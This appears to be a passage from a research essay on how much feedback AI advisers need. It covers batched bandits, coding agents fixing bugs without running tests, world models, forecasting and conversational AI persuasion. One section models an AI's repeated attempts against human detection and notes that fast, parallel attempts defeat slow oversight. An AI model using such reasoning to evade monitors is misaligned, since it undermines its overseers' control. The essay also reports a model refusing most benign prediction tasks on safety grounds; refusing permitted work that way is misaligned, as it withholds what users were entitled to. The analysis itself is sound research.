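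The figure for two rounds comes from balancing two losses. If one option is much worse than the other, the learner can lose up to about n in a first round of n trials. That round reveals any gap between the options larger than about 1/√n, so the learner may still lose up to about 1/√n on each later trial, or T/√n over T trials. The two losses are equal when n = T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million trials. For a million trials in three rounds, the schedule that Gao and colleagues recommend has about 2,700 in the first round, 136,000 in the second and 861,000 in the third, so most trials take place after the learner's last chance to learn from results.

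The number of rounds a learner needs to match full adaptivity, apart from logarithmic factors, grows as log log T, where T is the number of trials. With base-2 logarithms, log log T is about 4.3 for a million trials and 5.3 for a trillion. Gao and colleagues also proved that a learner gains almost nothing from adjusting the length of later rounds based on earlier results.

A stricter standard requires more rounds. When one option is far better than the rest, a learner with immediate feedback soon finds it, so the learner's regret over T trials grows only as log T. Esfandiari and colleagues gave a method that uses B rounds and has regret at most about T^(1/B) times as large. For a million trials, that factor is 1,000 with two rounds, 32 with four and 2 with only twenty.

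### Rounds that the learner cannot plan

In these results, whoever designs the experiment chooses when to look at the data. An adviser usually can't, because the shop owner decides when to write. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, Qiao and Wu (2026) studied learners that don't control when results arrive. If the options' averages stay fixed, the worst-case regret is at most about √α times what it would be with full adaptivity, where α is the largest ratio of a round's length to the number of trials before it.

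If reports come after 10 trials, 100 trials, 1,000 trials and so on, α is about 10, and the regret roughly triples. If one report comes after 100 trials and the next only after a million, α is nearly 10,000, and the regret can rise a hundredfold. A long gap between reports therefore does a learner a great deal of harm when it has just started, but little once it has evidence from a comparable number of trials.

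Having few rounds can increase regret further when the best option differs from case to case. Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, considered a choice between two options, such as two treatments, where the better one depends on the patient's characteristics. The difficulty depends on how many patients are close to the boundary, where both treatments work about equally well. A learner usually doesn't know this in advance. If it sees a result after every trial, not knowing adds no regret. With a small fixed number of rounds, not knowing multiplies the regret by a power of T, because the best length for the first round depends on the difficulty, and the learner has to choose that length before seeing any results.

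With two rounds and a single characteristic, Jiang and Ma's formula gives an exponent of 0.24 if average results change at most in proportion to changes in that characteristic. The penalty then grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of trials, T. Apart from logarithmic factors, it disappears once the number of rounds exceeds the order of log log T, the same slowly growing threshold as before.

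Learning in a few rounds also requires a large enough memory. In *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that can carry only W bits of memory from one round to the next. They proved that, with K options and a large total number of trials, it needs at least on the order of K/W rounds to match a learner that can adjust after every trial. In the hard case they constructed, half the options are good and half are worthless, so the learner needs on the order of K bits of information about which are which, but can carry only W bits between rounds. With 10,000 options and 100 bits of memory, it needs roughly 100 rounds, however many trials each round contains. A chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations could not learn in a few rounds unless someone, such as its developer, stored the results for it.

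Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. When the options stay the same and thousands of trials can run in parallel, a learner needs many trials but only a few chances to look at the results. Chemists who test thousands of compounds in each run can work this way, and so could the developer of a chatbot with millions of readers. The adviser in the shop example can't, because one owner supplies only one muddled result, and changing the number or timing of rounds wouldn't make up for the missing trials.

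### Changing conditions and opponents who adapt

If the options' averages can change, a few rounds are no longer enough. Esfandiari and colleagues proved that when rewards may follow any sequence, every learner whose T trials are split into B rounds has a worst-case regret of at least order T/B. At least one round must last T/B trials or longer, and an adversary can put the whole difference between the options into that round, after the learner has committed to its choices for it. With a million trials and four rounds, the regret is of order 250,000, compared with about 1,580 when the averages are fixed. Matching a learner that updates after every trial takes at least about √(T/K) rounds, where K is the number of options, or roughly 700 rounds for a million trials and two options.

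Qiao and Wu found that in adversarial problems, regret grows in proportion to √(b₁² + b₂² + …), where the b's are the lengths of the rounds. For a million trials, this square root is 1,000 if results arrive after every trial and 100,000 if they arrive only at the end of each of 100 equal rounds. Evidence gathered before a long wait for results doesn't protect the learner during it, because that evidence may no longer apply.

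Suppose someone sends phishing emails through a spam filter that its owner updates every day. A sender who learns each evening which messages got through can adjust to each update. A sender who gets only a monthly report is seriously handicapped, because most of the month goes to wording that the filter already blocks. The theorems assume the worst possible opponent, but most customers and patients change without trying to outwit anyone. In ordinary use, having few rounds should therefore harm a learner more than it would if people never changed, but less than it would against such an opponent.

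Changes in the questions can do similar damage. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) considers an adversary who chooses the learner's cases and can make those in one round so unlike all earlier ones that nothing the learner has found out applies to them. An adviser with excellent reports about selling garden chairs would be in this position if its next hundred clients asked about tax. Against such an adversary, a learner needs on the order of √(dT) rounds to do about as well as one that updates after every case, where d is the number of features that describe a case.

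### Plans with many steps

Each trial in a bandit problem is a single choice, but many plans have a long series of steps, and feedback may come after each step or only at the end. For example, a combination lock might have six wheels of ten digits each. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 60 tries, ten for each wheel. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, the thief could need a million tries, because a combination with five right digits gets the same result as one with none.

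Parallel trials help less with such plans than with a single choice. Suppose each wheel clicks only if all the wheels before it are right, and the thief has 1,000 identical locks but sees the results only at the end of each day. The thief can try every combination of the first three wheels on the first day and of the last three on the second. With only ten locks, the job takes six days. In general, N locks let the thief solve log₁₀ N wheels a day, so a hundred times as many locks adds only two wheels a day.

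*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for a standard class of multi-step problems. If a plan has H steps and each round contains N attempts at the whole plan, the number of rounds needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as H/log_d(NH), where d is the number of features that describe the situation and action at each step. The paper's example is a medical treatment with several stages. If an early stage doesn't work, patients may refuse to continue, which leaves doctors with too few patients to learn how to carry out the later stages. For a related class of problems, *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that no fixed number of rounds is enough as d grows, although the lower limit it proves, log log d, is tiny.

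The kind of report matters as well as its timing. If the lock displayed how many digits were right, the thief could change one wheel at a time, watch the number, and open the lock within about 55 tries without any clicks. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of report for plans of H steps, divided into m equal segments with one report at the end of each. When the report is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the paper's bound on the regret contains the factor exp(Hr/2m), where r is the largest reward a single step can bring. If Hr is 12, this factor is about 400 with one report, 20 with two and 2.7 with six. When the report is the total reward for the segment, extra reports hardly help.

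The difference arises because verdicts on long plans tend to be alike. People approve of a plan that is very good overall whether or not one step was poor, so their approval reveals almost nothing about that step. A total, such as a week's sales, still changes a little with every step. An adviser that hears from its client only once should therefore learn more from the week's sales figure than from being told that the plan worked.

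However, a total is not always enough to learn efficiently. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step problem in which the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the problem's dimension d if the learner sees only the total, but only as about d² if it sees a separate reward for each step. The paper also gives a method that learns efficiently from totals in many other problems, provided that the learner's strategies can lead to only a limited range of situations.

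*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single verdict of "good" or "bad" after each attempt can be enough if the verdicts follow a pattern that the learner can estimate. The silent lock has no such pattern, since a wrong combination rules out only itself. Few practical tasks are like this. Bread with slightly too little salt is still edible, and a baker who tastes it knows what to change. The lock is the clearest case for premise 1, and other tasks support the premise to the extent that they resemble the lock.

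### Failures that end the attempt

A failed trial may also prevent any further trials. As an illustration, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that someone notices each failure with probability q and puts a stop to everything. An attempt then has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability p, it fails and someone notices with probability (1 − p)q, or it fails unnoticed and the next attempt starts from the same position. Unnoticed failures only postpone the end, so the total chance of success is

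p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success (p) and each failure has a 10 percent chance of being detected (q), the system has a 9.2 percent chance of ever succeeding, however many tries it is allowed. If q is 50 percent, that chance falls to 2.0 percent. Blind retrying with no risk of detection reached a 95 percent chance of success after 300 attempts. With detection possible, the series ends after about nine attempts on average when q is 10 percent, and after about two when q is 50 percent.

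Better attempts greatly raise the chance of success, which is 71 percent when p is 20 percent and q is 10 percent. But a system that starts with p at 1 percent can expect only a handful of failures to learn from, so most of the improvement to 20 percent would have to come from something other than its own trials.

The formula assumes the attempts happen one after another. If 300 attempts happen at once, before anyone can react to the first failure, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 percent again. So anyone who wants to stop repeated attempts has to notice failures quickly as well as reliably.

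The term that matters in the formula is q, which depends on how closely people watch. The formula has no term for how quickly the system learns its own results. A reader who checks every suggestion may well raise q, and this protection would remain even if the system received perfect feedback. It belongs to the older argument for advice-only systems, that a person can refuse a bad plan.

If q is 1, there is only one attempt, and the formula reduces to p. Many important decisions allow only one attempt even when nobody is trying to detect anything, because the occasion never comes back. A family can sell its farm only once, and a lawyer can't repeat a closing speech to the same jury. In such cases a system that acts directly gains no advantage from trial and error over one that only gives advice, and the success of either depends on how well it can predict the result of its first attempt.

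## When prediction can replace trial and error

Engineers can't build many versions of a bridge to find out which one stands, so they calculate the loads, thicken any beam that is too weak, and build once. An AI system with a good enough model of the world could prepare advice in the same way. It could predict the results of hundreds of plans, discard the ones it expects to fail, and recommend the best. Delay, sparsity and filtering would hardly matter, because they affect only feedback from outside the system, and the first real attempt would succeed.

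According to the first half of premise 3, prediction cannot make up for missing feedback in this way. Researchers can now measure how well AI systems forecast, and the results vary greatly between tasks.

A model of the world needs to be accurate only where errors would make the plan fail. An engineer can misjudge the price of paint by half, but not the strength of the steel. In a long plan, an error at almost any step can cause failure. If a plan has 30 steps that must all work, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of working, the whole plan works 21 percent of the time. If the planner can detect a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, the plan works 93 percent of the time. Without detecting and retrying failures, the planner would need each step to work 99.75 percent of the time to do as well.

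### Repairing software without running it

Software is a convenient place to test the claim because running a program gives quick feedback that an experimenter can switch off. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied three coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read and edit files and run commands, on 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in public software projects. Two of the agents were commercial, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The third, OpenCode, used a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

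Each agent tried to repair every bug under five levels of permission, for 3,000 attempts in total. At the strictest level, the instructions forbade running tests or project scripts, and the researchers left out the other software the project needed to run. The next two levels allowed one and three test runs. The fourth allowed unlimited runs but reminded the agent that each had a cost, and the fifth had no restrictions. A repair counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's official tests. The table gives the percentage of bugs repaired in each half of the sample, one from the benchmark's Lite version and the other from its Verified version.

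| Agent and benchmark | No runs | One run | Three runs | Cost reminder | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Forbidding execution lowered the commercial agents' success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. OpenCode's average was the same with no runs as with unlimited runs. It did best with a single run, because test output from unlimited runs filled its limited context and it then often submitted no repair. Across all three agents, 547 of the 600 pairs of agent and bug had the same outcome with no runs as with unlimited runs. Of the rest, 29 succeeded only with unlimited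 runs and 24 only with no runs.

Despite the ban, Claude Code still attempted about 0.8 test runs per bug. Roughly half of those gave it a usable result, compared with about five usable results per bug when it could run tests freely. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified half with the test commands blocked, and Claude Code repaired 63 percent of the bugs instead of 67. With 100 bugs, a gap of that size could easily be chance, but it could also be real. The researchers could formally rule out a difference of five points or more in only one of the six comparisons, so it is quite possible that running code helps by a few points.

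Running code helped so little because the first repair was often right, and when it was wrong, running code often failed to reveal the error. Between 54 and 66 percent of the commercial agents' attempts consisted of a single edit, and when these agents succeeded, they nearly always found the right file whether or not they ran code. When a commercial agent failed to fix a bug both with and without running code, its own tests had passed at least once in 81 percent of cases for Claude Code and in every case for Codex.

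An agent that misunderstands what a function should do is likely to test for the wrong behaviour, and the test passes. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits the value of an observation to the information it carries, and such a test carries hardly any about the real fault. Good tests are also hard to write. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WitnessGym*, planted bugs in six Java projects to make 1,300 cases, and told agents each bug's type and location. The best agent wrote a test that exposed the bug in 68.9 percent of cases.

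Lin and colleagues found no sign that harder bugs need more trial and error. Of the 13 Verified bugs whose official repair changed four or more separate places, Claude Code fixed six without running code and three when running it. These are too few bugs to conclude that running code does harm.

The choice of bugs limits how far the result extends, because their official repairs are public and the models may have seen them in training. Lin and colleagues found that 24 percent of Claude Code's repairs and 1 percent of Codex's were identical with and without execution. This makes word-for-word recitation unlikely, but a model may still remember which file someone changed and why. Lin and colleagues also point out that OpenCode's model finished training before the Verified benchmark appeared. That is weak reassurance, because the bugs are older than the benchmark, and because the model repairs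 so few that its success rate could not fall much without execution.

Every bug also came with a written description, and the agents could read the whole project even when they couldn't run it. An adviser in a chat window rarely has anything like this. For the online shop, the equivalent would be the site's code, its sales records and every customer complaint. Lin and colleagues add that making a program faster, or finding certain security faults, may depend more on running the code.

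### Imagined execution

Some systems deliberately predict the result of running a program, a step known as imagined execution. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes QualityFlow, in which a model works through what a program would do on a test and judges whether it would pass. On a set of short, basic Python exercises, over 98 percent of the programs the model accepted were correct, and it accepted over 98 percent of the correct ones.

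Developers can train models to predict results instead of finding them by trial and error. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes models that learn from records of real program runs, which show the value of every variable after each line. If such a model is given the input 3 and a function that adds one to its input, it should predict that the next variable will be 4 and that the function will return 4.

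Prediction is harder for large projects. In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) asked models to predict whether tests of software from SWE-bench Verified would pass, what errors would occur, and how much time and memory the program would use. All the models, including the most advanced, had only modest success and were easily thrown off. This is compatible with the agents' success at repairing bugs in the same collection, because a repair may require correct predictions about only a small part of the program. A programmer can fix a loop that stops one item too early without knowing how much memory the program will use.

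A program's result may also depend on facts outside the program. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts the output of machine-learning programs, and its model receives a description of the setting as well as the code, because the data, the installed libraries and the time allowed all affect the result. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) uses predictions to discard weak candidates before they are run, which reduces the number of real trials but does not eliminate them.

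### Rules that the code does not reveal

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested what happens when a system lacks a decisive fact. Wynter prepared 25 proposed changes to ten open-source projects and planted 31 defects in them. Some defects were visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Others broke a project-specific rule, such as one that code handling stored data must not depend on code handling web pages. Three Claude models of different sizes tried to repair each change five times alone and five times with findings from an external checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but not the repair itself.

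The findings raised the share of successful repairs from 26 to 69 percent for the smallest model, from 46 to 90 percent for the medium one and from 45 to 93 percent for the largest. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the feature the change was meant to add. The ranges below cover the three models and show how successes were distributed before that final check.

| Kind of defect | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings |
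|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code | 14–15 of 15 | 11–15 of 15 |
| Project convention | 11–21 of 40 | 38–40 of 40 |
| Architecture rule | 5–19 of 45 | 35–45 of 45 |
| Several defects | 4–8 of 25 | 22–25 of 25 |

The findings helped the models a great deal with rules they otherwise had to guess, but not with defects they could detect on their own. General comments helped much less. When Wynter gave the two smaller models a review by GitHub Copilot, another AI tool, in its default configuration, their success rates did not change significantly.

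Incomplete findings could even do harm. One change had broken four calls to a function, and the checker reported only one. In four of five attempts, the smallest model fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired all four calls every time when working alone.

Wynter's company sells the checker, and the comparison was not perfectly even. The agents working alone were told to review the whole change, while the others were told to fix a list and could take a second session if problems remained. These differences probably account for some of the gain, but they don't easily explain why it was concentrated in the hidden rules.

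The agents also had no compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Of 851 apparent repairs, 50 did not compile, all in Rust or C++. Some called functions that don't exist. Compiling the code once would have exposed these errors, so the small benefit Lin and colleagues found may not carry over to every programming language.

The first findings arrived before the agent had tried anything, and between 63 and 86 percent of attempts never used the second session, so most of the gain came from learning a fact rather than from trial and error. A client who knows the project's rules could supply the same fact in the first message. But a general rulebook might be less effective than an exact location. Wynter cites earlier research in which files of project instructions did not generally improve agents' success.

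### Robots that look again

A robot can have all the relevant facts and still fail because it reasons badly about them. In *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025), Wang, Karnik and colleagues gave three models the positions of objects on a table and asked for a series of moves to put them in the right places. The open-loop planner kept to its first plan, while the closed-loop planners replanned after some of the moves, or after a move failed, using the current positions and a record of how the previous plan had gone.

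On the easiest task, packing coloured cubes into a basket, Gemini 2.5 Flash got every cube in place in 16 percent of trials when it planned all its moves in advance (open loop). Letting it replan once after a failure raised this to 38 percent. Also letting it replan halfway through the task raised it to 64 percent, and replanning every two moves raised it to 84 percent. Only the robot moved anything on the table, so the feedback was correcting the model's own mistakes about where things would fit.

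Extra attempts alone did not produce the gain. When the planner replanned every two moves without receiving its previous plan and the results, its success rate was 18 percent, barely better than open-loop planning. It still had the cubes' current positions, but no record of which placements had failed. Across all tasks and models, planners that received their previous plan and its results completed the task more often in 21 of 24 comparisons.

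More frequent feedback can also worsen performance. On the same cube task, Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 86 percent of open-loop trials but only 33 percent when it replanned every two moves, because each new plan gave it another chance to make a mistake. These models date from 2025, and current ones may well place more objects correctly on the first try.

Better prediction alone might not be enough to replace trial and error. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) studied a planner on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. The planner predicted the results of many possible movements and chose those that came closest to a picture of the finished task. When it predicted five steps ahead, it succeeded in 23 percent of trials without ever checking the real result, and in only 30 percent when it checked after every step. When it predicted thirty steps ahead,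 it succeeded in 36 percent without checking and 52 percent with checking.

Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which made every prediction exactly right. When the planner predicted five steps ahead, it succeeded 92 percent of the time with targets five steps away, but only 41 percent of the time with targets twenty steps away. A useful detour, such as moving the gripper around an object to get hold of it, can look like a step in the wrong direction if the predictions stop too soon. Predictions therefore have to extend to the outcome that matters, as well as be accurate. Predicting correctly that a new design will bring a shop more orders doesn't help much if half the customers return the goods a month later.

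Intermediate targets from an expert's demonstration, each five steps ahead, raised success from 30 to 76 percent. Here too, information supplied in advance helped more than watching the results.

Prediction can also make feedback more useful. In *Predictive Code Worlds* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a robot's program predicts what the scene should look like after each stage and compares this with a new observation. In one trial, a drawer that the robot had opened slid shut again without any error message. The observation no longer matched the prediction, so the program reopened the drawer.

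### Forecasting experiments on people and materials

Advisers often have to predict how people will respond, and one study suggests that AI models can do this with some accuracy. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely an outcome varies between people. Most of the effects were small, so a forecast of zero would often be close, but Astra was more accurate. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

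Such forecasts may still be too inaccurate for small improvements. For example, button wordings with sales rates of 4 and 5 percent differ by only about 0.048 standard deviations, which is less than the typical error in Vivalt's study. The forecasts could help the owner choose between a free-delivery offer and a new logo, but the owner would need a real comparison to choose between the wordings.

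The models' uncertainty ranges were also roughly calibrated, and were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. A system that can estimate its own uncertainty this well can ask for feedback where it needs it most. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate when study plans were longer, so part of the difficulty may be that forecasters know too little about the particular case.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) shows the risk of relying on simulated people. Models played the participants in two real trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. Without data from the trial, their predictions of vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points, and the effects they predicted varied erratically in size and direction. Models that learned from pilot data could predict individual decisions only in Sweden, where participants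 had answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to vaccination. A simple statistical formula using the same answers brought similar gains, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from the answers.

Laboratory results seem even harder to predict. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could rank the options in real experiments by measured result, mostly in chemistry, biology and materials science. The agents got a description of each experiment and up to eight hours per task, and could search the web and run simulations, but they never saw the measurements. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 on average for a random one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average on the 100 public tasks, 0.478, but refused more than half of them on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra completed them all and scored 0.431 at medium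 effort. The organisers chose most of these tasks partly for their difficulty, so the averages understate how well models would do on routine experiments.

Astra scored no better at its highest effort setting, although it typically worked 4.8 times as long on a task. Asking several models would not have helped much either, because their rankings matched one another more closely (0.52) than they matched the measurements (0.33). The models made the same mistakes, so their agreement would have given a reader false confidence.

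How well the models could predict a result sometimes depended on which property the laboratory measured. The task set included unpublished measurements of battery electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge inside a battery. Every model scored between 0.89 and 0.95 at predicting how well these liquids conduct electricity, but scores for predicting the range of voltages that the same kind of liquid can withstand ran from −0.55 to 0.07. A chemist could reasonably take the models' advice on conductivity without a trial, but would have to measure the voltage range.

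### Environments with unknown rules

In some tasks the system starts with almost nothing to predict from. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small computer games shown as coloured grids, with no instructions. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the player has to discover through interaction what the actions do, what the rules are and what the goal is. The player can't work these out before the first move, so an open-loop player, which chooses its moves without seeing their results, could win only by luck.

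AI systems nevertheless went from poor to nearly perfect scores within 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported a record of 30.2 percent, up from 7.8 percent. By November, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent. These results are more impressive because the scores depend on how many actions a system takes compared with a human player. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the score for a level falls with the square of the number of actions, so a player that needs twice as many as the human earns about a quarter of the credit.

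*Memento 3* (2026) notes that building a model of the game and trying out moves in that model do not count as actions. *Schema* (2026) describes agents that write a program imitating the game from what they have seen so far, then plan ahead with it, which reduces the number of real moves. A strong predictor still needs some feedback to learn the rules, but it can learn much more from each observation.

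The system also has to retain what it has worked out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent, at a lower effort setting, when the software preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. An adviser that starts each conversation afresh would be more limited still, because it would not have even the notes.

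Training can also leave a system better at recovering from mistakes than at avoiding them. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a small model before and after it practised tasks over many turns with feedback. In the same situations, the trained version chose the better next action only 43 percent of the time in a grid game and 47 percent in a programming task. Just after an error, these figures rose to 66 and 67 percent. In tests that allowed few turns, the trained version's advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. Limiting such a model to one suggestion would remove the situations where its training helps most, although Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the number of turns during training.

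### What a report is worth to a good predictor

Feedback is worth most where it carries facts that the system could not have inferred. Decision theorists express this as the difference between choosing after an observation and choosing now:

Value of feedback = E[max over a of E(U | a, result)] − max over a of E(U | a)

Here a is the next action and U is how good the outcome is. The first term is the expected U if the system sees the result before choosing, and the second is the expected U if it chooses at once. The difference is zero if the system would make the same choice whatever the result.

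Suppose visitors to the online shop keep leaving at the payment page, either because the delivery price appears too late or because the form rejects their postcodes. Each fault needs a different fix. If the adviser considers both equally likely, a report that identifies the fault raises its next suggestion's chance of working from 50 to 100 percent. If the adviser has read the page's code and is rightly 95 percent sure that the form is the cause, the same report raises that chance only from 95 to 100 percent.

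The calculation depends on the adviser's own probabilities, so an adviser that is wrongly 95 percent sure will undervalue the report. The agents that agreed with one another about the laboratory results might well have done the same.

The adviser can also sometimes learn the missing fact without a trial. The postcode fault existed before anyone gave advice, so the owner could have mentioned it in the first message. But if the adviser suggests a new returns policy, nobody knows how this shop's customers will react until the owner tries it.

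## What a system learns from its reader during a conversation

According to the second half of premise 3, the feedback an advice-only system receives cannot make up for the feedback it lacks. That depends on what the feedback is about. If the owner of the online shop reads a suggestion and types "we tried that last year and customers hated it", the system learns within seconds how the owner took its advice. It may not learn what customers did until weeks later, if at all.

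An adviser in a chat therefore gets fast feedback on its effect on the reader, and slow, often interrupted feedback on its effect on the world beyond the reader. For the shop, the slow feedback matters most, because the owner can like the wording of a button without customers buying more garden chairs. But if someone uses a chatbot to win votes or sell subscriptions, most of the job is changing the reader's mind, and the chatbot gets fast feedback on that.

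### A report, an answer and a dialogue

A system that writes a printed report on home insulation has no information about its reader, but one that answers a single question has a little from the question itself, for example that the house is old and the budget small. These details help the system choose what to say, but they aren't feedback, because nothing it wrote affected the question. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) includes this difference in its formal model of chats, where the user's first prompt depends only on the user and each later prompt also depends on the model's earlier replies. Feedback about the system's effect on the reader therefore starts with the second prompt.

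A dialogue of seven turns gives the system six chances to adjust. It can change course after a single message, because a typed reply can contain much more than whether the last message worked. For example, a reader who writes "I don't mind the price, but my husband couldn't stand the noise" rules out one line of argument and suggests another. If readers reported only whether each message worked, six replies would be enough to detect only very large differences between approaches.

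Replies can also mislead, since people write "good point" out of politeness. People also learn how to use the system. *When Both Sides Adapt* cites evidence that they reword their prompts to get better answers and use a model less after noticing its mistakes. A friendlier or more detailed message may therefore have nothing to do with whether the last argument was convincing.

### Dialogue compared with a static message

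Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much dialogue adds to persuasion. Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. They could stop at any point between two and ten turns, and on average stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Others instead read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

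Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than its static message did, and those with GPT-4.5 moved it 3.60 points further. The researchers describe these as gains of 41 and 52 percent. In the version for the journal *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues add that the static messages alone moved opinion by 6.1 and 6.9 points. (The first percentage doesn't quite fit, since 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1.)

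In the same figures, a message that takes about a minute to read, from a system that never saw the reader's reaction, had roughly two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation, so much of the persuasion needed no feedback.

### Adapting to replies or saying more

Feedback from people's replies explains only part of the remaining third. The models in the conversations also had more time and space to make their case. The experiments can't separate these two causes directly because they had no condition in which people read an equally long text without replying.

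Other results from the same experiments suggest that the amount of information mattered a great deal. The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight sets, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One set relied especially heavily on the reader's replies, telling the model to draw out the person's views thoroughly before arguing, a technique known as deep canvassing. It did worse than the basic instruction.

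Knowing more about the reader in advance also helped little. Some models received the participant's initial rating and reasons, and sometimes details such as age and political party. This information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. But models without it could still learn much of it during the conversation, so the comparison understates how much knowing the reader helps.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the same five arguments and facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Afterwards, 79 percent of the chatbot group said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29 percent of the essay group. But the share who said they were more inclined to act was 29 percent in both groups. The study had only 43 participants, so it is weak evidence that essays and chatbots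 have the same effect on willingness to act, but it suggests that interaction can affect opinions even when the facts are the same.

*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared a chatbot with a single message adapted to the reader's demographic group. Both made people more willing to get screened, with no significant difference between them, although people spent much longer with the chatbot. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference between one-shot and interactive formats, but it included only eight one-shot conditions and four interactive ones.

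Feedback may matter more when people hold a belief for reasons of their own. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studied 789 US adults in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Those who discussed their conspiracy belief with a model for five turns ended up believing it less than a control group, some of whom had read a fact sheet. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of such dialogues with 1,297 people and found that they still worked when the model offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. This suggests that the dialogues worked mainly because of the facts, but people's replies may have helped the model choose which facts to give. If one photograph convinced someone that the shooting was staged, they need an answer about that photograph, which a general fact sheet may not contain.

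### Expert persuaders and an AI slowed to human speed

A later experiment reduced how much an AI could say but left the feedback it received almost unchanged. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes, but the AI still shifted opinion more than they did.

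In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written in their place. The researchers also added a constrained AI, which had to match the debaters' approximate message length and response time.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with the unconstrained AI |
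|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | — |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |

The constrained AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its conversations lasted 6.4 turns on average, compared with 6.5 for the unconstrained AI, so it saw about as many replies. But it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect was about 30 percent smaller than the unconstrained AI's, which was roughly 14 points. The constraint also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, more than it lowered their sense that the AI understood them, which fell by about 7.

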